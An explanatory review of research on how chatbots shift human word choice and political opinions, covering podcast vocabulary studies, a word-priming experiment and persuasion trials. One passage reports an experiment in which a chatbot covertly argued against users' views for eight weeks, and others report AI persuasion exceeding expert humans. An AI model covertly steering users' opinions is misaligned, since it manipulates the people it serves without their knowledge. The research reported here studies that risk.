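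Studies of published text usually can't show whether writers have picked up models' words or pasted in their output. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 with that from 2023–2024. Words that models overuse became more common in 26 of the 34 languages and rose by an average of 15.1 percent across all 34, while comparison words declined by 4.5 percent. Either could explain the increase. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that the vocabulary of online students' essays changed after ChatGPT's release, but found no meaningful change in the broad topics they discussed.

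Words used in unscripted speech are unlikely to have been pasted from a model. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words that models overuse, 14 became more common and 6 less common. The combined frequency of all 20 rose by roughly 23 percent, while that of their synonyms hardly changed. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether models caused the increase, since the words might have been spreading anyway.

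*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to showing that ChatGPT caused the change. Its latest version covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a comparison from words it neither favours nor avoids, combined to match the favoured word's trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected from the comparison. In a sample of podcasts of all kinds, the rise was only 9 percent. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise.

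They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 3 percent had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot can change how people speak, although the experiment lasted a single session.

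The change Yakura and colleagues found in people's word use was concentrated in the few words ChatGPT favoured most, and most of the vocabulary hardly changed. They conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent safeguard against model collapse, which is too strong if it means that human data no longer help.

People can also move away from a model's word choices. After the press made "delve" famous as a sign of AI writing, its use fell to 15 percent below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in the general sample. OpenAI's later models also used the word less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which drew less attention, stayed more common than before.

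Some evidence suggests that people still add variety when they work alongside models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

### Can chatbots shift opinions gradually?

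People may defend their opinions more firmly than their choice of words, but a writing assistant can still influence those opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, which affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people who write with AI spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and extending the AI's suggestions.

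Open argument has a larger effect. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across nearly 19,000 conversations. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of AI's persuasive effect remained after a month.

But the AI in these conversations was trying to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with models that only discussed the topic. The models told to argue had a large and statistically significant effect on people's views. The others had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

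Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested gradual influence directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks:

| Condition | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up | 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point |
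| An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points |
| An ordinary chatbot only | Comparison group |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

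The experiment is good evidence against rapid covert persuasion. This chatbot was built to change people's minds and barely did so in eight weeks, and a model with an accidental bias would probably push less hard on any one issue.

The experiment is weaker evidence about slow drift across a whole population. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so it had few chances to persuade people who rarely discussed the policy. It also argued against views that people already held, whereas a model might have more influence on questions they had never considered. The comparison group used a chatbot too, so if all chatbots make people a little blander or more agreeable, the comparison would not show it.

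Eight weeks is also too short to show whether small shifts add up. If every eight weeks added another percentage point, the total would be 6.5 points after a year. But if each shift faded at the rate found after open persuasion, only about 16 percent of it would remain after two months, and the total would level off at about 1.2 points.

To find out whether people are moving toward the models, researchers would have to follow them for years, and Sourati and colleagues note that such studies are lacking. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers, so researchers could randomly vary what people read in everyday use. Until such results exist, developers can use text from before ChatGPT as a reference point that chatbots haven't influenced, but it can't show how people have changed their minds since.
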